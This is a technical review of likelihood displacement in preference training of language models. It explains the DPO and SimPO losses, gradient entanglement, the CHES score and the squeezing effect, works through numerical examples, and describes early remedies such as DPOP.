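# Preference-learning methods designed to counter likelihood displacement

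## What likelihood displacement is and how it is measured

Likelihood displacement is a side effect of training a language model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Training reduces the loss, the quantity it is designed to minimize, but the model ends up less likely to produce the better answers than it was at the start. The effect was identified in 2024 in experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method introduced the year before, and several of DPO's successors share it. Researchers have since proposed many changes to DPO to prevent the drop or keep it small, most of which alter the loss function.

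### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Each training item is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y+ and a rejected response y−. Human raters or another AI model decide which response is chosen and which is rejected. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in many experiments in this field, several language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the chosen and rejected responses from their answers. The two responses can be very similar. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the chosen response reads "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected response is the same except that three of those words are missing.

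A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so researchers use their natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This is the sequence log-probability, ln π(y|x), where π is the model, x is the prompt and y is the response. It is never above zero and, for real responses, is far below it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports a training run on mathematics problems in which chosen responses had log-probabilities of about −166 and rejected ones about −350. The difference between the two is the margin, here 184.

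To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses with the chance that a rater prefers one of them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a numerical reward r and sets

P(y+ beats y−) = σ( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, developers first use this rule to fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for diverging from a reference model. The reference model is a fixed copy, usually of the language model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an earlier stage that trains it to imitate example answers.

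Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best possible solution to the RLHF problem has a known form: π(y|x) equals π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it sums over all possible responses. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The first term, which remains, is the implicit reward. Inserting it into the Bradley-Terry model and taking the negative logarithm yields the DPO loss for one pair:

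L_DPO = −ln σ( β ln [ π(y+|x) / π_ref(y+|x) ] − β ln [ π(y−|x) / π_ref(y−|x) ] ).

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. Its gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, has two equally weighted parts. One raises the log-probability of y+, and the other lowers that of y−. The weight is largest where the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. Because both parts act on the same parameters, their sum can lower the log-probability of y+. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, which is true of each part taken alone but not always of their sum.

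### SimPO's variation

Many of the later remedies build instead on a second method, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which drops the reference model from the loss. This was partly to avoid running two models, as DPO does, and partly because the reference model plays no role when the trained model generates text. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a higher average log-probability per token for the rejected response than for the preferred one.

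SimPO therefore uses that average as its reward. Dividing by the number of tokens, |y|, matters because a sum of log-probabilities falls with every added token. If every token has probability 0.5, a response of ten tokens has a log-probability of −6.9 and one of a hundred tokens −69.3, while the average is −0.693 in both cases. The SimPO loss is

L_SimPO = −ln σ( (β/|y+|) ln π(y+|x) − (β/|y−|) ln π(y−|x) − γ ).

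The target margin, γ, is a constant that sets how far the chosen response should lead the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a β between 2.0 and 2.5; a common β for DPO is 0.1. Without length normalisation, their models produced long, repetitive text.

### How the loss can improve while both probabilities fall

In both losses, the expression inside σ is a difference. For DPO, it equals β times the current margin minus β times the margin under the reference model, which is fixed. The loss on a pair therefore falls whenever the current margin grows. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that the loss decreases when the chosen response's shift in log-probability, relative to the reference model, exceeds the rejected response's shift. This can happen even when both responses become less likely, for example when the chosen response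 shifts by −1 and the rejected one by −3.

For example, suppose the model's possible answers to a prompt fall into three categories: the chosen response, the rejected response and everything else. Let β be 1 and let the reference model be the model at the start of training.

| | Start | After training | What one would hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rejected response | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
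| All others | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Margin | 0.288 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.288 | 0.288 |

The margin starts at ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.288 and ends at ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.386. The DPO loss starts at −ln σ(0) = 0.693, as it always does when the model equals its reference, and ends at −ln σ(1.386 − 0.288) = 0.288. (This equals the first margin only by coincidence.) The loss improved even though the chosen response lost half its probability and three in four answers now come from a category about which the pair carries no information. The last column shows a model that changed as DPO's designers intended, and its loss is the same. SimPO's loss doesn't distinguish the two cases either. With single-token responses, β = 1 and γ = 0, it drops from 0.560 to 0.223 in both columns.

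*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the DPO loss over all combinations of the two probabilities, for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest as the rejected probability approaches zero, whatever the chosen probability is. The loss therefore allows displacement without requiring it. Why displacement happens so often in real models is a separate question, and the answer depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses.

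### The definition, and when displacement does harm

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and formal definition of likelihood displacement. Suppose that training has reduced the preference loss over a dataset. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the average of ln π(y+|x) over all pairs is lower after training than before. It has occurred for a single pair if ln π(y+|x) is lower for that pair. The average can hold steady even when many preferred responses lose probability, because others gain it. The definition requires the loss to fall in order to exclude runs where training fails and ruins the model.

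Probabilities sum to one, so any total probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as a response with the opposite meaning. The size of the fall is a poor guide to the harm, as they found by training small models on one prompt at a time with single words as responses. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, but the responses that gained notably were lowercase "yes" and versions of the word with a leading space. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell only from 0.65 to 0.44, but "yes" and "Yeah" were among the responses that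 gained.

The distinction is harder to make outside such toy settings, because two long answers to an open question may differ in many ways. Razin and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say in general what kind of response gains probability.

### Reports from before the effect had a name

Several groups had seen the fall earlier in 2024. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) credited Pal and colleagues with describing it and added their own case, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. The implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both declined while the gap between them widened. They thought this was to be expected after supervised fine-tuning. Also in April 2024, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reported falling chosen log-probabilities on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Advancing LLM Reasoning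 Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) compared three training methods on one model and found that the chosen responses' implicit reward fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under KTO and NCA.

Razin and colleagues also count *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) and a paper by Liu and colleagues among the early reports. Razin and colleagues' term, "likelihood displacement", is now the usual one, though *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) discusses the same fall under the heading "confidence degeneration".

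### Measuring the fall itself

The change in chosen log-probability measures displacement directly. It is the average of ln π(y+|x) after training minus the same average before training. In the three-response example, it is ln(0.20/0.40) = −0.693. Tracking this change with DPO takes little extra computation, because the implicit reward of the chosen response is β times the change whenever the reference model is the starting model. In that case, a chosen reward below zero on a training chart means displacement. SimPO has no reference model in its loss, so one has to keep the starting model for comparison.

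Yang and colleagues measured Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback pairs held out from training and found that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses dropped there too, so the drop is not limited to the examples the model trained on.

This is the only commonly used measure that detects displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. It cannot separate benign from catastrophic cases because it involves only y+. Researchers also disagree about whether a higher value makes a better model. In the three-way comparison of April 2024, the method with the highest chosen rewards was also the best at reasoning and DPO was the worst on both, which suggests that displacement harms reasoning. But in the mathematics run mentioned earlier, an added loss term that directly rewards the chosen response raised its log-probability from −166 to −126, and the model's performance got worse. In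 SimPO, as γ increases, the log-probability of chosen responses falls, while the quality of the model's answers first improves and then declines. In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) take the view that limited displacement helps a model generalise but too much hurts it. The evidence fits that view best, though nobody has quantified the point at which displacement becomes harmful.

Papers often also report reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. Like the loss, it depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so a model can score well on it no matter how far the likelihood of the chosen response has fallen.

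### Measuring the answers

The remaining measures are based on the text the trained model generates, not on the training pairs. Three benchmarks are used often, and all of them use an AI model as the judge. The set-ups below are those Meng and colleagues used in 2024.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805, from five datasets | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rate |
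| Arena-Hard | 500 technical problems | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, in eight categories | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Rating from 1 to 10 |

The raw win rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins against the opponent. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a length-controlled win rate. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, and that the corrected score leaves out the part of that prediction due to length. The correction raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

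Arena-Hard does not correct for length, which can change which method ranks higher. In one of the comparisons by Meng and colleagues, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6% to 21.0% but lost on length-controlled win rate by 23.8% to 32.1%. CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average. MT-Bench scores differ little between methods, so a gain of a tenth of a point is very weak evidence that a remedy works. Nine methods applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct all scored between 6.7 and 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, while their length-controlled win rates ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%.

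None of the three benchmarks can detect displacement. A model can score well even if the log-probability of the chosen responses has fallen sharply, as long as the probability moved to other good answers. Razin and colleagues take DPO's record on general instruction-following as a sign that displacement there is often benign. A higher score after a change to the loss is also weak evidence that the change reduced displacement, because it may have improved the answers for another reason. The case for a remedy is stronger when its paper reports both the benchmark score and the change in chosen log-probability.

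The refusal rate, the share of unsafe prompts that a model declines to answer, comes closer to showing which responses gained probability. SORRY-Bench supplies such prompts and a judge model that labels each response as a refusal or not. Responses to these prompts fall into two recognisable groups, refusals and compliant answers, which is why Razin and colleagues chose this setting to show that DPO can make a model less safe. If a model was trained with refusals as the chosen responses, a falling refusal rate points to catastrophic displacement, but confirming it requires the log-probabilities. Displacement can also occur while the rate stays steady, if probability moves from one wording of a refusal to another.

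## Why chosen responses lose probability: the analyses of late 2024

The DPO loss allows but does not require a chosen response to lose probability, so the cause must lie in how training steps change the model. Three groups studied those steps in the second half of 2024. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived a formula for how much one training step changes each response's log-probability. Razin and colleagues identified which internal representations make the chosen response lose probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examined where the probability goes when training makes a response less likely.

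### What one training step does to each response

The gradient of ln π(y+|x) is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. It gives the direction of change that raises the log-probability of the chosen response fastest, and its length, or norm, measures how steep the rise is. Write g+ for this gradient and g− for the gradient of ln π(y−|x). A DPO step on one pair changes the parameters by

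Δθ = C (g+ − g−), with C = η β σ( r(x, y−) − r(x, y+) ).

Here η is the step size and r is the implicit reward. C is always positive.

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step. To get the inner product ⟨a, b⟩, one multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions. This gives

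Δ ln π(y+|x) ≈ C ( ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ )

Δ ln π(y−|x) ≈ C ( ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖² ).

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by C‖g+ − g−‖², which cannot be negative. A small enough DPO step therefore never shrinks the margin on its own pair, but the chosen response gains probability only if ‖g+‖² is larger than the inner product of g+ and g−. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's probability depends on the gradient of the other.

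Many of DPO's relatives weight the two gradients differently. With d_w as the chosen weight and d_l as the rejected weight, the general form is

Δ ln π(y+|x) ≈ η ( d_w ‖g+‖² − d_l ⟨g+, g−⟩ )

Δ ln π(y−|x) ≈ η ( d_w ⟨g+, g−⟩ − d_l ‖g−‖² ).

The chosen response loses probability when ⟨g+, g−⟩ exceeds (d_w/d_l)‖g+‖². In DPO, the weights d_w and d_l are equal. Since an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two norms, a DPO step can lower the chosen response's probability only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues observed that it often is. If the chosen gradient is much longer and the two point in similar directions, both responses gain probability, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe.

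Suppose g+ has norm 2, g− has norm 4 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is 2 × 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. Under DPO, the chosen log-probability changes by C(4 − 4.8) = −0.8C and the rejected one by C(4.8 − 16) = −11.2C. The margin grows by 10.4C while both responses become less likely.

Yuan and colleagues suggested choosing the weights so that

d_w / d_l = ‖g−‖ / ‖g+‖.

The chosen response's log-probability then rises and the rejected response's falls if ⟨g+, g−⟩ is below ‖g+‖‖g−‖, which holds unless the gradients are exactly parallel. In the example the ratio is 2, so with d_w = 2 and d_l = 1, the chosen log-probability rises by 3.2η and the rejected one falls by 6.4η. This correction amounts to rescaling both gradients to length one before subtracting them, so that the longer one no longer dominates. Any ratio between 1.2 and 3.33 also works in this example, and this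 range was later called the disentanglement band.

The correction helps little when the two gradients are nearly identical, because rescaling cannot make them point in different directions. The gain of the chosen response is proportional to one minus the cosine. If the cosine in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the gain would be 0.08η, so the chosen response would stop falling but would barely rise. The correction also requires the norm of each gradient separately, whereas ordinary training computes only their weighted difference.

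The formula also helps explain why losses behave differently. In SimPO, d_w/d_l equals |y−|/|y+|, so a chosen response shorter than its rejected counterpart gets the larger weight. Adding an SFT term increases d_w without changing d_l. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with ten losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with paired summaries. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall. The four losses that directly reward a high chosen log-probability raised it. So did SPPO, which gives each response its own target and has a d_w/d_l ratio above one. SimPO lowered the average per-token log-probability of both responses. These results fit the formula, though the losses differ in more than their weights.

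### Shared tokens and similar gradients

The gradients of two responses should point in similar directions when the responses share much of their text. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum of token gradients, and a token that appears in both responses after similar text contributes nearly the same vector to each. Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses of equal length that differ in one token in the middle. They assumed that the model gives the later shared tokens at least as much probability after the chosen token as after the rejected one. A DPO step then leaves the probabilities of the tokens before the difference unchanged, raises the probability of the chosen token, and lowers the probability of every shared token after it. The chosen response therefore loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

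They tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early model with little capacity by current standards, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely during training. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and it fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The token gradients also matched the analysis. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some shared words were almost parallel.

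With both endings in this experiment, the chosen response lost probability even though the measured gradients did not satisfy the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues think this probably happened because the small-step approximation was too loose. The formula ranked the three cases correctly, since higher cosines went with larger falls, but it got the direction wrong in two of them. The formula is therefore better evidence about what makes displacement worse than about whether a given training run will produce it.

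The token analysis led to a second proposal, a loss that compares only the tokens that distinguish the two responses. The model would learn which tokens these are, with a penalty for selecting too many. This would reduce the inner product itself, whereas rescaling the gradients only changes how large it can be before the training step goes wrong.

### Displacement with one prompt and one-word answers

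Shared text cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-word responses in Razin and colleagues' experiments had no text in common. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model has to agree or disagree with. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers.

The chosen token's probability dropped by 0.21 to 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Displacement was thus harmful when the two responses had similar meanings, but benign when the models were trained to prefer "Yes" over "No".

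These results undercut several earlier explanations:

- *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* had attributed the fall to limited model capacity or to many training examples competing with one another. A model with eight billion parameters has ample capacity to learn a single one-word answer, and there was no second example to compete with.
- Pal and colleagues had blamed pairs that differ in only a few tokens. In their analysis the damage occurs in the shared text after the difference, and a one-token response has no such text.
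- Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had expected the fall as a consequence of supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues obtained similar results with models that had skipped that stage.

Any of these factors may still make displacement worse, but none of them is necessary for it.

### Why "Yes" can gain when training prefers "No" over "Never"

To choose its next token, a language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding h. It stores another vector, the unembedding W_z, for each token z in its vocabulary. The inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩ is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A token's log-probability therefore rises only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change in logits across all tokens.

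For one-token responses, the margin is the difference between two logits, ⟨W_{y+} − W_{y−}, h⟩. A gradient step that increases it adds a multiple of h to W_{y+}, subtracts the same multiple from W_{y−}, and moves h in the direction W_{y+} − W_{y−}. The chosen response can lose probability because the move in h affects every token's logit. The logit of a token z outside the pair changes in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_{y+} − W_{y−}⟩.

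In this example, unembeddings have only two coordinates (real ones have thousands). "No" is (1.0, 0.2), "Never" is (1.2, 1.0) and "Yes" is (−1.0, 0), so "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −0.8). A unit step of h in this direction has the following effects, given the starting probabilities shown.

| Token | Starting probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.65 | −0.36 | −0.134 |
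| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | −1.04 | −0.814 |
| Yes | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.426 |

"No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but both fall relative to "Yes". The unembeddings of the two negative words are so similar that subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that no longer points towards "No". The table leaves out the direct changes to the unembeddings, which raise the logit of "No" by ‖h‖² and lower that of "Never" by the same amount. Displacement occurs only if the effect through h is stronger than these direct changes.

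Razin and colleagues proved the general version. The chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger the quantity

⟨W_{y+}, W_{y−}⟩ + Σ_z π(z|x) ⟨W_z, W_{y+} − W_{y−}⟩,

where the sum runs over all other tokens. The first term measures how similar the two responses are. The second is large when tokens that the model already finds likely lie in the direction of the update. These are also the tokens that gain most. Since unembeddings often encode meaning as directions, this offers a reason why probability can go to a word with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues checked the geometry and found that W_{y+} − W_{y−} often has a relatively large component perpendicular to W_{y+}.

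Adding training examples can strengthen the effect. An extra pair lowers the probability of the original pair's chosen token if its rejected response is that same token. It can also do so when neither of its tokens matches the original chosen token, if the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings and the model, given the original prompt, already assigns a higher probability to the extra pair's chosen token than to its rejected one. The embedding condition is easy to meet because prompts in the same dataset nearly always have hidden embeddings with positive inner products.

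### From single tokens to the CHES score

A longer response has one hidden embedding for each position, which the model computes from the prompt and all earlier tokens. Razin and colleagues showed that the change in ln π(y+|x) also depends on inner products between these embeddings. Products between an embedding from y+ and one from y− usually lower the chosen response's probability, and products between two embeddings from y+ usually raise it. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on how wrong the model's predictions are at the two positions. The coefficients were mostly positive in the three models and two datasets examined.

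Setting every coefficient to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. Let H+ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen response, and H− the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES(y+, y−) = ⟨H+, H−⟩ − ‖H+‖².

This score has the same form as the bracket in Yuan and colleagues' formula for DPO, ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩, but with the sign reversed and sums of embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the data and no gradients, so it is practical to rank every pair in a dataset. In the tests described in the next section, higher-scoring pairs produced larger falls in the chosen response's probability.

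The CHES score rests on several simplifications. The theory behind it treats each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can move independently, although in a real model one network produces all the embeddings, so a change for one text affects others. The theory also assumes infinitely small steps, considers one pair at a time, and describes the rate of change at one moment, not the outcome of a full run. The score simplifies further by replacing the coefficients with a constant and leaving out the unembedding terms, even though those terms explain the one-word experiments. A good match between CHES scores and actual displacement is therefore an empirical finding that the theory makes plausible but does not guarantee.

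Response length also affects the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If every inner product were 1, a pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected response would score 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000. Swapping the lengths would give 20,000 − 40,000 = −20,000. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data with a length-normalised version, which divides the first term by |y+||y−| and the second by |y+|². With this version, both pairs would score zero.

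### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland first analyzed the effect of pushing down the rejected response. For a single token choice, a step that lowers ln π(y−|x) by acting directly on the logits reduces the rejected token's logit by η(1 − π(y−|x)) and raises every other token's logit by η times that token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.80 gets eight times the increase of a token with a probability of 0.10, so after the softmax, probability has shifted from the less likely token to the more likely one.

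The table shows two cases with η = 1. The step acts only against the rejected token.

| Token | Unlikely rejected token: before | After | Likely rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest other token | 0.80 | 0.893 | 0.40 | 0.594 |
| Chosen | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| Another token | 0.09 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.302 |

In the first case, the rejected token has almost no probability to lose, but the chosen token loses nearly half of its own, all of which goes to the most likely token. In the second, lowering the rejected token's probability frees a fifth of the total, and all other tokens gain. Ren and Sutherland call the first outcome the squeezing effect. They prove that, in this setting, the rejected token's probability always falls and that of the most likely other token always rises. They also describe general trends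 in which squeezing gets worse when the distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected token is less likely.

Both conditions are common in preference training. Pretrained models tend to have concentrated distributions, and datasets often contain responses from humans or other models, which the model in training would rarely produce. Ren and Sutherland see this as one reason DPO works better on-policy, meaning with responses the model itself generated.

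To find out where the probability went, they trained six small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets. Besides the chosen and rejected responses, they tracked rephrased versions of both and several unrelated texts. Every type of response they tracked became less likely during DPO. They also looked at the token to which the model gave the highest probability at each position, given the prompt and the preceding words of the chosen response. The combined log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning.

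This is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated. It doesn't show that any particular response gained probability, because each top token is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the previous top tokens, so the top tokens strung together are not a text the model would write. They also aren't necessarily good tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

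They also tested the explanation by making the rejected response likelier before DPO, which should reduce squeezing if that response's low probability causes it. To do this, they ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the top tokens' log-probability initially dropped instead of rising. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against a model trained with the standard procedure, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. Together, the log-probabilities and win rates support the explanation, though the win rates alone would not show that squeezing was responsible.

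### Where the three accounts agree and disagree

Yuan et al. and Razin et al. both start from the inner product of g+ with g+ − g−. Yuan et al. leave the gradients unspecified, so their formula applies to any model and shows the effect of the weights in a loss. Razin et al. make assumptions about the model to determine which responses have similar gradients and which tokens gain probability.

Razin and colleagues proved that a chosen response of one token can lose probability only if training changes the hidden embedding h. In their experiments, where h could change, the token did lose probability. This doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues' proof that the chosen token's probability rises, because that proof holds h fixed and lets training change only the unembeddings. The proof also assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly over a number of candidate tokens.

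They raise the same objection to Ren and Sutherland, whose analysis of squeezing also uses a fixed embedding. In the first case in the squeezing table, if the step also pushes the chosen token up with equal weight, the changes to all other logits cancel. The chosen logit rises by 1, the rejected one falls by 1, and the chosen token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.23. So squeezing alone cannot explain why DPO lowered the chosen token's probability in the one-word experiments.

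The objection is right for that setting, but it does not rule out squeezing in longer responses. The two pushes cancel because they act on the same distribution. Once the responses diverge, the model predicts each next token from different text, so the push in favour of y+ no longer offsets the push against y− at each position. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated with both pushes and long responses, and they consider their conclusions consistent with those of Razin and colleagues. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still relies on the fixed-embedding setting, on the grounds that several effects found there also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models.

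The accounts disagree more clearly about which pairs cause damage. By the CHES score, the damage comes from pairs with similar responses, while in the squeezing account it comes from pairs with an unlikely rejected response, however different that response is from the chosen one. The gradient formula is consistent with both, since a fall in the chosen response's probability requires the two gradients to have similar directions and the rejected gradient to be long. An unlikely token also tends to have a longer gradient, because the model's prediction is further from it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) supports this link in models that process images and text. It traces squeezing to "easy" rejected responses, which the model already ranks far below the chosen ones. The factor C is small for these pairs, but often not small enough to offset the size of the rejected gradient.

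Of the two explanations, similarity has better support. Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated itself. The rejected responses were therefore not especially unlikely at the start, yet displacement still occurred. But Ren and Sutherland's experiment with extra fine-tuning suggests that a rejected response's low probability adds to the problem.

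*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two parts of the DPO update separately and suggests that the push against rejected responses may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. A remedy for likelihood displacement that weakens this push could therefore lose some of that advantage.

Negative gradients cause a related effect in group-relative reinforcement learning, where a model generates several answers to a prompt and training makes the below-average ones less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, makes the same simplification as Razin and colleagues, treating embeddings as freely trainable, and uses it to derive a score that identifies harmful tokens before the update.

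### Four questions to ask of a remedy

The analyses suggest four questions for judging the methods that researchers have proposed since.

1. Does the method alter the update that lowers the chosen response, or only oppose it? In the one-step formula, the downward push is d_l⟨g+, g−⟩. A method can reduce it by lowering the rejected weight or by avoiding pairs and tokens with similar gradients. Alternatively, it can leave the push in place and add a stronger one in the other direction. Either approach can keep the chosen log-probability from falling, but the second leaves the cause intact.

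2. Did the researchers measure the effect on held-out pairs? A loss that directly rewards the chosen responses in the training set will make those responses likelier almost by construction. That tells us little about how the model treats good answers it has not seen.

3. Where does the probability go? The chosen log-probability cannot show this, so researchers have to track other responses too, as Ren and Sutherland did.

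4. Does behaviour improve where displacement does harm? Refusing unsafe requests and solving mathematics problems are better tests than general instruction-following, because probability that leaves a correct response in these tasks is likely to go to a wrong or harmful one.

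## The first remedies of 2024: extra likelihood terms and data filtering

The first remedies predate these analyses. In February 2024, Pal and colleagues published *Smaug*, which introduced DPO-Positive (DPOP), a version of DPO with a penalty that applies when the chosen response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. Two months later, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* added an SFT term to the DPO loss. Both methods keep DPO's training pairs and do more to raise the chosen response's likelihood. Later that year, Razin and colleagues instead kept the DPO loss and removed the pairs that cause likelihood displacement.

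### DPOP's penalty

In controlled experiments, Pal and colleagues had traced displacement to pairs whose responses differ in only a few tokens, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one wrong number. The DPOP loss for one pair is −ln σ(u), with

u = β ln [ π(y+|x) / π_ref(y+|x) ] − β ln [ π(y−|x) / π_ref(y−|x) ] − βλ max( 0, ln [ π_ref(y+|x) / π(y+|x) ] ).

Without the last term, this is the DPO loss. The last term is zero while the model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the reference model does. When the response's log-probability falls below its value under the reference model, the term subtracts βλ times the difference, where λ is a positive constant.

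In the one-step formula, the chosen and rejected weights both equal βσ(−u) when the penalty is off. When it is on, the chosen weight becomes (1 + λ)βσ(−u) and the rejected weight keeps the same form, so d_w/d_l is 1 + λ. In the earlier example, where the gradients had norms of 2 and 4 and a cosine of 0.6, the chosen response gains probability if this ratio exceeds 1.2, which requires λ above 0.2. If λ exceeds 2.33, the rejected response gains probability too. But the penalty switches off once the chosen response returns to its reference probability, and ordinary DPO may then lower it again. On such pairs, DPOP therefore tends to keep the chosen response near its reference probability rather than raise it further.

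The table returns to the earlier example with three categories of answers, with β and λ both set to 1.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | DPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| As intended | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Displaced | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.288 | 0.511 |
| Displaced, rejected lower still | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.125 |

DPOP's loss, unlike DPO's, is higher for the displaced model than for the intended one. But the model in the last row has the lowest DPOP loss, even though the probability of its chosen response has halved. A model can still offset the penalty by making the rejected response less likely.

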